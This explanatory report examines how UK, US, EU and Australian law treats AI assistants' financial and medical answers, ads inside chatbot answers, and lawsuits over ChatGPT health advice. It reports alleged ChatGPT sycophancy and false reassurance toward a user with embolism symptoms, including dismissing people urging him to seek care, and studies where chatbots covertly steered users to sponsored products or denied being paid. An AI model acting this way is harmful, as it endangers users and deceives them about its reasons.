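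In November, the FCA issued a statement on agentic AI, which can take actions such as moving money as well as answer questions. The statement told firms to communicate transparently with customers, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*. Two days after that report, the FCA (2026) announced that a third of UK adults believed they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that used AI. People often can't tell whether an advertisement used AI, so the figure is a better measure of suspicion than of how many promotions used it. The FCA advised people to check the firm before investing.

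### Whether disclaimers can correct the misunderstanding

In the August survey, 73% of young investors knew that AI can be wrong, so a notice that the assistant "can make mistakes" would tell most of them nothing new. The survey suggests that they are more confused about what happens after a mistake. Because 44% thought AI's financial information was regulated, at least 17% must have believed both, and some of that group may assume that a regulator will deal with any errors.

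A more useful notice would tell users that they can't complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about the answer, and would link to free guidance. It would probably work best next to an answer about a particular pension or fund. A notice under every reply, including those unrelated to money, would soon become easy to ignore.

Evidence from Australia suggests that even a specific warning would leave many people confused. Advisers there must warn clients when their advice is general and does not consider the client's circumstances. When the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) tested this warning for *Financial advice: Mind the gap* (2019), nearly 40% of people who received it still thought the adviser had to consider their circumstances. Participants were judging human advisers. A chatbot could confuse people less, or it could confuse them more, particularly if it had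 just asked for their age and salary.

Voluntary disclaimers can also disappear. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found medical disclaimers in 26% of language models' answers to health questions in 2022 but in fewer than 1% in 2025. The same could happen to financial warnings if users find them annoying and no regulator can require them. Which? has already found that some assistants give too few warnings when they answer questions about money.

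Disclaimers could also help AI companies defend against negligence claims, though not always, because consumer law limits unfair terms. The FCA's request could make users more aware of their lack of redress, but it could still make redress slightly harder to get.

The FCA could test disclaimer wordings by showing them to randomly chosen users and measuring what people understand and what they do next. After reading a good disclaimer, the woman with the £60,000 pension might call Pension Wise before withdrawing it. If she withdrew it anyway, she would still have to pay the tax.

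### The American publisher exclusion

American law also regulates investment advice, but its main exception raises a different problem for ChatGPT. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Advisers generally must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first. The main exception is for publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation".

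The Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the adviser registration of Christopher Lowe's company after he was convicted of offences that included taking a client's money. When he continued to publish investment newsletters, the SEC sued to stop him. The Court ruled for Lowe because the newsletters gave every subscriber the same disinterested commentary and were not tailored to any client's needs. It held that such publications presumably fell within the exclusion as long as communication with subscribers remained "entirely impersonal".

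A reply to "I'm 58 with $60,000 in my retirement account, so should I sell this fund?" is hard to describe as impersonal. It also has no circulation, since only one person receives it. An AI Overview that summarises analysts' views of a company is closer to Lowe's newsletter than a chatbot that remembers a user's income and holdings, particularly if people who make the same search see much the same text. If a company earned commission on the funds its assistant recommended, the commentary would also be harder to call disinterested.

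Even outside the exclusion, OpenAI would be an investment adviser only if it were in the business of advising for compensation. But in its 1987 guidance, the SEC did not require advice to be a company's main business, and suggested that giving specific investment advice on more than rare and isolated occasions could be enough. The argument that finance is a small part of what ChatGPT does is therefore weaker in the US than in Britain. Subscriptions could count as compensation. It is less clear whether free use involves compensation, although the SEC interprets the term broadly.

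OpenAI would also have a free speech defence. Three justices in *Lowe* would have decided the case on First Amendment grounds. They distinguished between speaking to the public and taking charge of a client's affairs. ChatGPT falls between the two because it can discuss a person's whole portfolio without controlling it.

The SEC's actions on AI have mostly concerned companies that already present themselves as advisers or brokers. In March 2024, two advisory firms agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have required brokers and advisers to deal with conflicts of interest in their predictive software, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

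The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, told its members in 2024 that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI. A broker must therefore supervise its chatbot and make sure the chatbot's messages to customers are fair and balanced. FINRA has no such authority over AI companies that are not members. In January 2024, FINRA, the SEC and state regulators warned investors not to rely solely on AI-generated information.

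The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deals with banking, credit and debt. In 2023 it warned that banks could break the law if their chatbots gave customers inaccurate information. The statute that created the bureau also covers financial advice to consumers on individual matters, including credit counselling and debt management. It excludes publications whose recommendations are "not tailored to the individual needs of a particular consumer", so an AI company whose assistant writes someone a personalised plan for paying off credit cards could fall under the bureau's authority. Such a case looks unlikely soon, because the CFPB has sharply cut its enforcement since early 2025.

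### Australia and the European Union

Australian law has the same practical gap as Britain's. Legal commentary from Mondaq calls it ironic that output from a general AI model is unregulated, while what looks like the same service from a licensed firm is regulated. ASIC has focused on licensed firms, and in 2024 it reported on how 23 of them were using or developing AI.

Australia's definition of advice could nevertheless reach further, because it includes an opinion that people could reasonably regard as intended to influence a decision about a financial product. A disclaimer also does not settle whether advice is personal. In 2021 the High Court ruled that the bank Westpac had given personal advice when its staff phoned customers and encouraged them to move their retirement savings to its accounts, even though the staff had told them the advice was general. The Court looked at what a reasonable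 customer would have expected the bank to consider.

In the EU, investment advice means a personal recommendation about a transaction in a financial instrument. The recommendation must be presented as suitable for the person or take their circumstances into account, and it must not be addressed only to the public. A ChatGPT answer that named a fund for a 58-year-old about to withdraw her pension could meet that definition, although whether EU law applies also depends on whether the company provides investment services as a regular business. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, told investment firms in 2024 that they remain responsible for decisions made with AI. In March 2025 it warned the public that AI tools freely available online are neither authorised nor supervised by financial regulators.

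## Advertising inside AI answers

Google began testing advertisements inside AI Overviews in 2024. ChatGPT carried none when Which? first tested it in 2025, but OpenAI began showing them to American users on 9 February 2026. Companies can now pay to appear beside an answer about insurance or, in the US, a prescription drug. Advertising law covers the ads but only sometimes covers the answers beside them.

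### How the ads work

OpenAI shows ads to adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. By October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

ChatGPT uses one system to write answers and another to find ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and uses a language model to pick candidates. Advertisers compete in an auction that considers relevance as well as price. OpenAI says the model writing the answer has no information about whether an ad is present, Search Engine Land reports. Because the ad system works from the conversation, an ad can presumably appear whether or not ChatGPT has searched the web.

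Outside tests support the claim that ads stay apart from answers. SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial searches for *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* and found ads on 26% of them, always below the answer. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that academic researchers collected 3,602 ads using 91 simulated accounts and also found them clearly separate from the text. But these tests can't show whether a company has trained its model to write answers that earn more advertising money, a concern raised in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model*.

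The simulated accounts represented neighbourhoods with different incomes. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If one neighbourhood's median income were $50,000 higher than another's, its account's odds of seeing an ad would be a little over a third of the other's (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). The researchers could not explain the pattern, and it does not prove that OpenAI targets poorer people.

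Google can place ads above or below AI Overviews in every country that has them. In January it also placed ads inside the overviews in 12 countries, not including the UK (Google, *About ads and AI Overviews*). Ads in AI Mode reached ten more countries in October, and Google planned to add the UK by the end of the year (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). American users can now see sponsored results when they ask AI Mode a follow-up question (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*).

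Google promises clear labels, but some of its experiments make ads harder to recognise. In September it tested ads that looked like ordinary AI Mode text under the word "Sponsored" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*). An October test appeared to mix paid products with unpaid ones, and Schwartz could not tell from screenshots whether the items under "All products" were ads (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*). Anthropic, by contrast, says Claude will remain free of ads (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026).

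### The companies' rules on health and money

At launch, OpenAI said ads could not appear near health topics. In April it stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, still prohibits ads in conversations that involve serious financial hardship or a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend.

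The woman asking about ibuprofen and lisinopril might see ads. She has mentioned her father's health, but OpenAI may not count high blood pressure as a sensitive condition. A man who says he is behind with his rent should see no ads, but he might see some if he asks only which credit card charges the least interest.

On its help page, OpenAI makes the broader promise that ads are not eligible to appear near "personal health". If ads appear beside ordinary questions about someone's medicines, regulators could argue that the promise is a deceptive practice.

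OpenAI also restricts who can advertise. It approves health and finance advertisers case by case, and generally only in the US. Eligible health categories include supplements, medical tests and hospitals, but not prescription drugs, and eligible finance categories include credit cards, personal loans and brokerages. OpenAI bans ads for debt settlement, credit repair and "debt assistance services", and all government ads. In Britain, these rules would probably block ads from firms selling IVAs, but they also seem to block ads for the free help that StepChange and MoneyHelper offer.

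Google has gone further on medicines. It kept healthcare ads out of its AI answers until this spring, when it began a small test in the United States, according to PPC Land's *Google breaks healthcare ad ban in AI Mode* (2026). *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google added prescription drugs in October. Two months earlier, Adthena's *Pharma in Google AI Mode* had found no leading prescription brands among 50,000 AI Mode ads, though ads for cold remedies and Medicare plan comparisons did appear beside health questions.

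In January, Google also excluded finance from ads inside overviews. It is unclear whether Google still does. The exclusions never covered ads above and below an overview, so a reader could already see a loan or clinic ad next to one.

### Ads, paid links, unpaid mentions and repeated sales copy

Suppose a woman asks an assistant, "Which weight-loss injection works best?" An online clinic's ad, marked "Sponsored", appears below the answer. The answer links to a pharmacy that pays the AI company for each customer. The assistant recommends Wegovy, a brand of semaglutide, because many of the pages it retrieved discuss that drug. The answer also includes the claim that patients lose 20% of their weight in six months, which comes from another clinic's sales page. She may read these parts as one recommendation, but the law treats them differently.

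| What she sees | Main rules in the UK and US | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad | Advertising law, including special rules on medicines and investments | Mainly the advertiser; also the AI company for its labels |
| Paid or referral link | The same law, with a duty to make the payment clear | The seller and the AI company |
| Unpaid mention | Usually no advertising rules; consumer law or negligence may apply | The AI company, if anyone |
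| Sales copy restated as fact | Advertising law for the original page; unsettled for the assistant's sentence | The seller for its page; possibly the AI company for the sentence |

The main problem with the pharmacy link is that the payment is hidden. British consumer law bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the payment is clear. EU law requires companies to disclose payments that affect search results, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has told search engines since 2002 to distinguish paid results from unpaid ones. A notice buried in the AI company's terms would probably not satisfy any of these rules.

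The Wegovy recommendation is different because nobody paid the assistant's provider to make it. The Advertising Standards Authority's (ASA) code expressly excludes unpaid search listings, and an assistant's unpaid mention looks similar. The tax-refund links in Which?'s test probably fall into the same category.

The 20% figure is the hardest to classify. On the clinic's page, a logo and a "Buy now" button show readers that the clinic is selling something. The assistant repeats the claim without them, in a neutral tone. The AI company can argue that it did not want to promote the clinic, and the clinic can argue that it did not write the answer.

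AI companies can also help write the ads. OpenAI's *Ad tools terms* disclaim responsibility for errors in ads that its tools generate, which leaves the advertiser with most of the risk, but the contract does not bind regulators. OpenAI would also have a weaker defence under Section 230 if its own tool had introduced a false claim.

### A weight-loss medicine

In the UK, the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 and the ASA's code both prohibit advertisements to the public that are likely to lead to the use of a prescription-only medicine. An advertisement can break this ban without naming a drug. In July 2025 the ASA ruled against several advertisers of weight-loss injections, including some that named no drug, because all such injections are prescription-only.

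An ad for "Wegovy from £99" below a British user's answer would therefore be unlawful, even if it were clearly labelled as an ad. An ad for "weight-loss injections" would probably be unlawful too. A clinic could advertise a consultation about weight management, as long as the ad did not indirectly promote the medicine. Google's rules forbid advertisers to use prescription drug names for promotion outside the US, Canada and New Zealand. But certified online pharmacies may still target ads at people who search for those names, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Medicines Policy Regarding Prescription Drug Terms*.

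The assistant's unpaid mention of Wegovy is probably lawful, because the regulations define an advertisement as something "designed to promote" a medicine. But a statement can be an advertisement even if nobody paid for it. In *Damgaard* (2009), a Danish journalist had published claims on his website about a rose-hip powder for joint pain. The EU's Court of Justice held that information from an independent third party could count as advertising a medicine, and left the Danish court to decide whether his did. The British definition comes from the EU directive that the court was interpreting. An AI company could point out that its assistant was answering a question, whereas Damgaard had chosen to publicise a product.

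American law lets drug companies advertise prescription medicines to the public but requires them to present the risks as well as the benefits, which is difficult in a short ad. In 2009 the FDA sent letters to 14 drug companies whose search ads described what a drug was for but left out its risks. An ad that gives only the drug's name can normally omit the risks, unless the drug has a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind. Wegovy has carried a boxed warning for a possible risk of thyroid tumours.

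AI answers could make the exception for name-only ads more troublesome. If an answer explains that a drug treats a particular illness and the ad below it gives just the drug's name, the reader learns what the advertised drug is for, but the company has paid only for the ad and may have disclosed none of the risks. The first version of Google's healthcare test also excluded ads with text disclaimers or with wording fixed in one position, which drug companies often use for safety information. It is unclear whether the October test lifted that restriction.

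The clinic's 20% claim also needs evidence. The FTC expects health claims to rest on competent and reliable scientific evidence, which usually means randomised trials in people. In a large trial of Wegovy, patients lost an average of about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, which would not support a claim of 20% in six months. In 2025 the telehealth company NextMed agreed to pay $150,000 to settle FTC allegations, including that it had made unsupported weight-loss claims.

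If an assistant repeated the 20% figure, the FTC could still pursue the clinic over its page. Pursuing the AI company would be harder, because it sold no injections.

### A high-risk investment or a debt solution

Suppose a man in Britain asks where to put £5,000 for a high return, and a cryptocurrency exchange's ad appears below the answer. The ad is a financial promotion, so generally an authorised firm or a crypto firm registered with the FCA must issue it, or an authorised firm must approve it. It must warn him that he could lose all his money, and it can't offer a bonus for joining. The exchange must also give a first-time customer at least 24 hours to reconsider. Issuing an unlawful promotion may be a crime, and a customer who invested because of it can usually recover the money.

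The rules apply to anyone who "communicates" the promotion, which includes causing someone else to communicate it. If the exchange publishes promotional pages across the web so that assistants will repeat them, the FCA could argue that the exchange caused the repetition. The AI company might rely on an exemption for businesses that only pass on other people's material. But the exemption requires that they don't select or modify the material, and a model that summarises web pages does both.

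The FCA would still have to show that the assistant's words amounted to an invitation or inducement. "Bitcoin rose last year" is only a fact, while "Buy some before it rises again" is much closer to a promotion. Even then, without payment or a link to the exchange, the AI company could deny that it intended to persuade anyone.

The US does not generally require an authorised firm to approve investment ads. Registered advisers and brokers must avoid misleading claims, and anyone paid by an issuer or dealer to publicise a security must disclose the amount. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million after promoting a crypto token on Instagram. Her post included "#AD", but the SEC objected that it did not mention her $250,000 fee. An AI company that took money to recommend a security in its answers might therefore have to disclose the amount as well as label the recommendation "Sponsored".

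The law also regulates how debt firms earn money. Debt packagers advise people and then pass them to providers of IVAs and similar products. In 2023 the FCA banned packagers from taking referral fees from those providers. American rules stop companies that sell debt relief by phone from charging a fee before they have settled a debt. OpenAI's ban on debt ads is stricter than either rule, but it does not stop ChatGPT from retrieving a debt company's web page and repeating its claims.

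### Whether people notice

Most of these laws depend on people recognising an ad. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people do. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five recent models. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so people choosing at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time. The chatbots recommended books from this fixed catalogue, not from the live web.

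| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot displayed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

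Labels and an advance warning nearly doubled the accuracy score, on which people who noticed no bias scored zero. But they reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People may see a label and still trust the chatbot's reasons for buying the product.

The results are less worrying for ads that stay below the answer, as OpenAI promises its ads will. Putting sponsored books first without persuasive text made little difference to what people chose. The danger is that advertisers could influence the answer itself, though the study does not show that any company allows this. Choosing a free novel matters much less than choosing a loan, so people may be more careful with a loan, but they may also find it harder to judge the chatbot's reasons.

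In an earlier experiment with 179 people, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) put ads into the text of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. About half of the participants who were shown a "sponsored" label did not notice it. Some mistook advertising links for references and thought the chatbot was drawing on credible sources. People seeking health advice could make the same mistake, since a link to a supplement shop looks much like a citation. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

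In a survey of 48 people for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 65% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable. But that dislike offers little protection to people who don't notice the ads.

Users may protect themselves by changing how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which most of 23 models, when mildly instructed to favour sponsors, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A short request for a comparison table cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models, probably because a table puts the prices side by side. Someone comparing loans could also ask for a table of interest rates, fees and total repayments, but would still need to check the figures.

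### Advertising the assistant's own accuracy

AI companies also advertise their assistants, and a false claim about accuracy can make a company liable even when no individual answer would. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerously wrong dose once in every 1,000 answers, but the company advertises no more than one such error in 10,000. A patient who sues over a wrong answer must prove a duty of care, carelessness and harm, but a regulator can act on the false claim before anyone is hurt. Section 230 is unlikely to protect the company, because the company wrote the advertisement itself.

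Texas used this approach against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses without searching the web. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates such figures.

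A rate that low is very hard to prove. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. Finding none in 1,000 summaries would only rule out rates above about one in 330 with the same confidence.

The advisory firms Delphia and Global Predictions settled with the SEC in March 2024. Delphia had said it used clients' personal data to help its models choose investments, but it did not. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The SEC did not have to show that either company's investment advice was bad.

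In 2025 the FTC brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text. The tool's developers had trained it mainly on academic writing, so the company used a figure from one kind of text to sell the tool for others. A health assistant's maker would make the same mistake if it tested answers about common adult medicines and then advertised the resulting accuracy figure to parents.

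The FTC has been less willing to hold companies responsible for what users might produce with their tools than for the companies' own sales claims, which were the issue in the Workado case. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate detailed but false customer reviews. American states are now using the law on deceptive claims to challenge how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's safety.

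A true figure can mislead if people are likely to misunderstand it. In the Oxford experiment, the models scored 95% on their own, but people using them did far worse. An advertisement that promised patients "95% accuracy" would report the model's test result correctly but mislead them about how well they would do with it.

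## Lawsuits by people who followed ChatGPT's medical advice

On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice kept him at home for weeks with symptoms of blood clots in his lungs, and that he nearly died. Plaintiffs in at least three other suits from 2026 accuse OpenAI of giving medical advice without a licence. None of the allegations in these suits has been proven.

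### What Winters alleges

Winters's account comes from Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed to start the case. He is 55 and began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024, mostly for everyday questions and Bible study. Doctors diagnosed him that year with a bacterial overgrowth in his intestine and chronic prostatitis, after he had long felt they were dismissing his symptoms. ChatGPT was cautious at first. When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, it listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025, he alleges, it was writing him a daily schedule of supplement doses and rarely advised him to consult a provider.

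On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell and gave ChatGPT his blood pressure readings. It mentioned a neurologist, but ruled out some conditions and told him his vital signs were normal. Four days later he became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. Emergency medical staff examined him and said he seemed stable. ChatGPT then attributed his symptoms to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It allegedly told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". He took leave from his church and spent most of his time in a recliner.

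On 10 June he could not stand and had to crawl to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of the floor between him and his chair, and it explained how to get back to the chair but did not tell him to seek help. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". About two weeks before the embolism, it allegedly suggested that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. Hours before the embolism, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT replied that it was "not something dangerous".

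A pulmonary embolism is a blockage in an artery of the lung, usually caused by a clot that travelled from a vein in the leg or pelvis. Sitting still for long periods raises the risk. On 13 July doctors found massive clots in both of Winters's lungs and strain on the right side of his heart. He spent time in intensive care and needed rehabilitation, and he says he lost his career and his home.

It is unknown whether ChatGPT searched the web during these conversations. It had a search tool by then, but most of the answers his lawyers quote interpret his symptoms, so the model may well have written them from its training and what it had stored about him.

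### The claims, the remedy and OpenAI's reply

Winters makes eight claims. In four, he alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly or failed to warn about its dangers, under both product liability and negligence. He also alleges unfair business practices, negligence through breach of California's medical licensing laws, and a violation of the privacy right in the state constitution. The privacy claim is unusual because it rests on the idea that ChatGPT interfered with his freedom to think for himself. In the remaining claim, against Altman personally, he alleges that Altman took over the safety work before GPT-4o's launch and cut it from months to days.

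Besides damages, Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help and refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment. He also wants OpenAI ordered to destroy GPT-4o, delete data taken from users, and stop offering ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users would notice its destruction far less than the other orders. Refusing all treatment requests, for example, could stop ChatGPT from answering whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril.

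OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026).

The case has joined a group of ChatGPT suits in San Francisco, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026). A February court order had brought together twelve cases, most of them about delusions, suicide and psychological harm (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). One court handles the steps before trial because the cases share legal and factual questions, but this does not mean that any claim is sound. A ruling in another plaintiff's case that ChatGPT is a product would help Winters, but he would still have to prove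 what caused his embolism.

### The Rosenthal suit and two deaths

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, makes similar accusations in a suit reported in October. He alleges that he was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he started consulting ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), he claims that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He argues that this broke California law.

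Rosenthal may find causation harder to prove than Winters. A scan can show a clot, but someone who asks a chatbot about psychiatric drugs may already be getting worse, so a court would have to separate the effect of the advice from the course of the illness. But Rosenthal had a doctor whose instructions can be compared with ChatGPT's. If the records show that he was stable on one dose and fell ill after changing it on ChatGPT's advice, that would be strong evidence.

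Two suits concern deaths. Leila Turner-Scott sued in May over her son Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose after ChatGPT gave him information about drug doses and interactions. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the conversations involved an earlier version that is no longer available (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). In the other suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). It is unknown whether ChatGPT searched the web in any of these three cases.

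### Negligence on the Winters facts

California law generally requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others, though judges make exceptions for reasons such as unforeseeable harm. This rule helps Winters argue that OpenAI owed a duty of care. OpenAI's best precedent for an exception is the mushroom case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which is unrelated to Winters despite the similar name. The federal appeals court thought that a general duty to check books would burden free speech, though a publisher could choose to take on that duty. Its reading of California law does not bind California courts. Putnam was also further removed from the book's text than OpenAI is from ChatGPT's answers, because it had bought finished copies from a British publisher.

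OpenAI has argued in other cases that it had no duty. When a woman sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument fits Winters's case less well because he was the user, the danger was to him, and he had described his symptoms to ChatGPT in detail.

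To prove breach, Winters has to show that a reasonable company would have acted differently. His lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refused some requests automatically, such as those for copyrighted song lyrics, so OpenAI could have built a similar block for medical emergencies. When a man reported that he was too dizzy to stand, it could have told him to call an ambulance without needing to diagnose the cause.

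OpenAI also had some warning. Before the summer of 2025, it had written that emotional over-reliance on its models needed more research, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too eager to agree with users. ArentFox Schiff also cite OpenAI's admission that safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, but this is weaker evidence of what the company knew in June because the admission came later.

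In OpenAI's favour, reasonable care does not require every answer to be correct. The emergency staff who examined Winters in person on 8 June did not send him to hospital either, and ChatGPT's answers were based on his own description. If a company had to stop every conversation about dizziness, many people who had only stood up too fast would lose useful answers.

Causation looks like the hardest element to prove. Winters's lawyers argue that ChatGPT contributed to his embolism by encouraging him to stay in the recliner, and that it delayed his diagnosis. Evidence for one explanation can weaken the other. His doctors concluded that he developed the embolism because he had been immobile, but they also thought that a series of smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, he was probably ill before ChatGPT gave him any advice about resting, and the delayed diagnosis is his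 better argument. ArentFox Schiff write that doctors blamed immobility "from following the chatbot's advice", but in the medical notes that his lawyers quote, the doctors do not attribute his immobility to that advice.

OpenAI can dispute the immobility theory by citing the complaint, which describes him as too dizzy to move around his home. He might have stayed in the chair even without any advice. ChatGPT also gave him stretches and offered him a plan for trying to stand.

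The delay theory depends on whether a clear warning in mid-June would have prevented the embolism. If there was a 70% chance that the warning would have sent Winters to hospital, and a 60% chance that doctors there would have found the clots in time, the chance of prevention was 42%. California courts generally require medical causation to be more likely than not, so he would lose on those figures even though each step was likely. He can improve his odds by testifying that he would have gone to hospital. His many questions about whether he really needed a doctor support that testimony, although he refused to listen to his church.

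Damage is the easiest element to prove, since nobody disputes that a massive embolism is a serious injury. The amount of damages is less clear. Winters had taken leave from his church about a month earlier because of the dizziness, so OpenAI can argue that he would have lost some income to his illness anyway.

### The disclaimer and Winters's own choices

ChatGPT displayed a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. OpenAI can argue that Winters read this notice for a year, knew he was using software, and rejected advice from people who could see him. His wife is a registered nurse. On this view, he made a bad decision with a fallible tool, as people have long done with search engines and medical encyclopedias.

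A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), partly because of such notices. ChatGPT, answering without access to the web, had invented an embezzlement accusation against a radio host, who sued for defamation. But the journalist who received that answer had quickly established that it was false, whereas Winters believed the answer he received.

His lawyers reply that a general notice cannot outweigh months of confident, personal reassurance. They also allege that ChatGPT told him "well-meaning church members" did not understand his recovery, undermining people who might have corrected its advice. Another of their examples dates from 14 July, the day after the embolism, when ChatGPT allegedly dismissed his wife's wish that he enter rehabilitation as "pressure". That exchange could show how the system behaved, but it cannot have caused the embolism.

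Winters could still win if a jury found him partly at fault. California reduces a claimant's damages by their share of the fault, in product liability cases as well as negligence cases. If he proved $2 million in losses and the jury put 40% of the fault on him, he would receive $1.2 million. His own choices would defeat the claim only if the jury decided that ChatGPT's answers had made no real difference.

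### Dangerous words or a dangerous design

To win his product liability claims, Winters would first have to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product. In the mushroom case, the judges refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, because product liability developed for physical things and applying it to ideas could make authors afraid to write. They distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. They also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

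The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) came closer to Winters's position. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with role-playing chatbots on Character.AI. The case did not involve web search. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling came before any trial, and the companies reportedly settled with Garcia and four other families in January 2026, so no appeal court will review it.

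One way to separate content from design is to imagine the same advice in a book. If a medical guide said that groin tenderness is usually harmless, a reader who was harmed would be complaining about an idea. Winters complains that ChatGPT stored information about his faith and fears, adapted its answers to them, agreed with him too readily and had no working way to flag an emergency. OpenAI could change all of those features without taking a position on groin pain.

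The distinction is less clear in practice. ChatGPT's memory and flattery did not cause his blocked arteries, and his case still depends on the claim that ChatGPT falsely reassured him about his symptoms. OpenAI can argue that his complaint about "design" is really about what ChatGPT said. The missing emergency alarm therefore seems a stronger basis for the claim than the religious language, since a court could judge the alarm much as it would judge a smoke detector.

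Under California's two tests, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. OpenAI would have a stronger defense under the second test, because a jury would have to weigh Winters's injury against the help ChatGPT gives millions of other people. Winters would answer that the jury should compare versions of ChatGPT with and without an alarm.

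He may also be able to use OpenAI's later improvements as evidence. The company reported in May 2026 that a new model had cut factual problems in health answers by 71%. California generally bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence, but it has allowed them in strict product liability claims since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

The complaint needs some corrections. Its paragraph on consumer expectations is about chatbots that encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which is not what happened to Winters. The complaint also relies on statutes for claims on behalf of people who have died. His lawyers have brought several other suits against OpenAI and probably reused text from them. They can amend the complaint, but these careless errors give OpenAI easy objections to raise at the start of the case.

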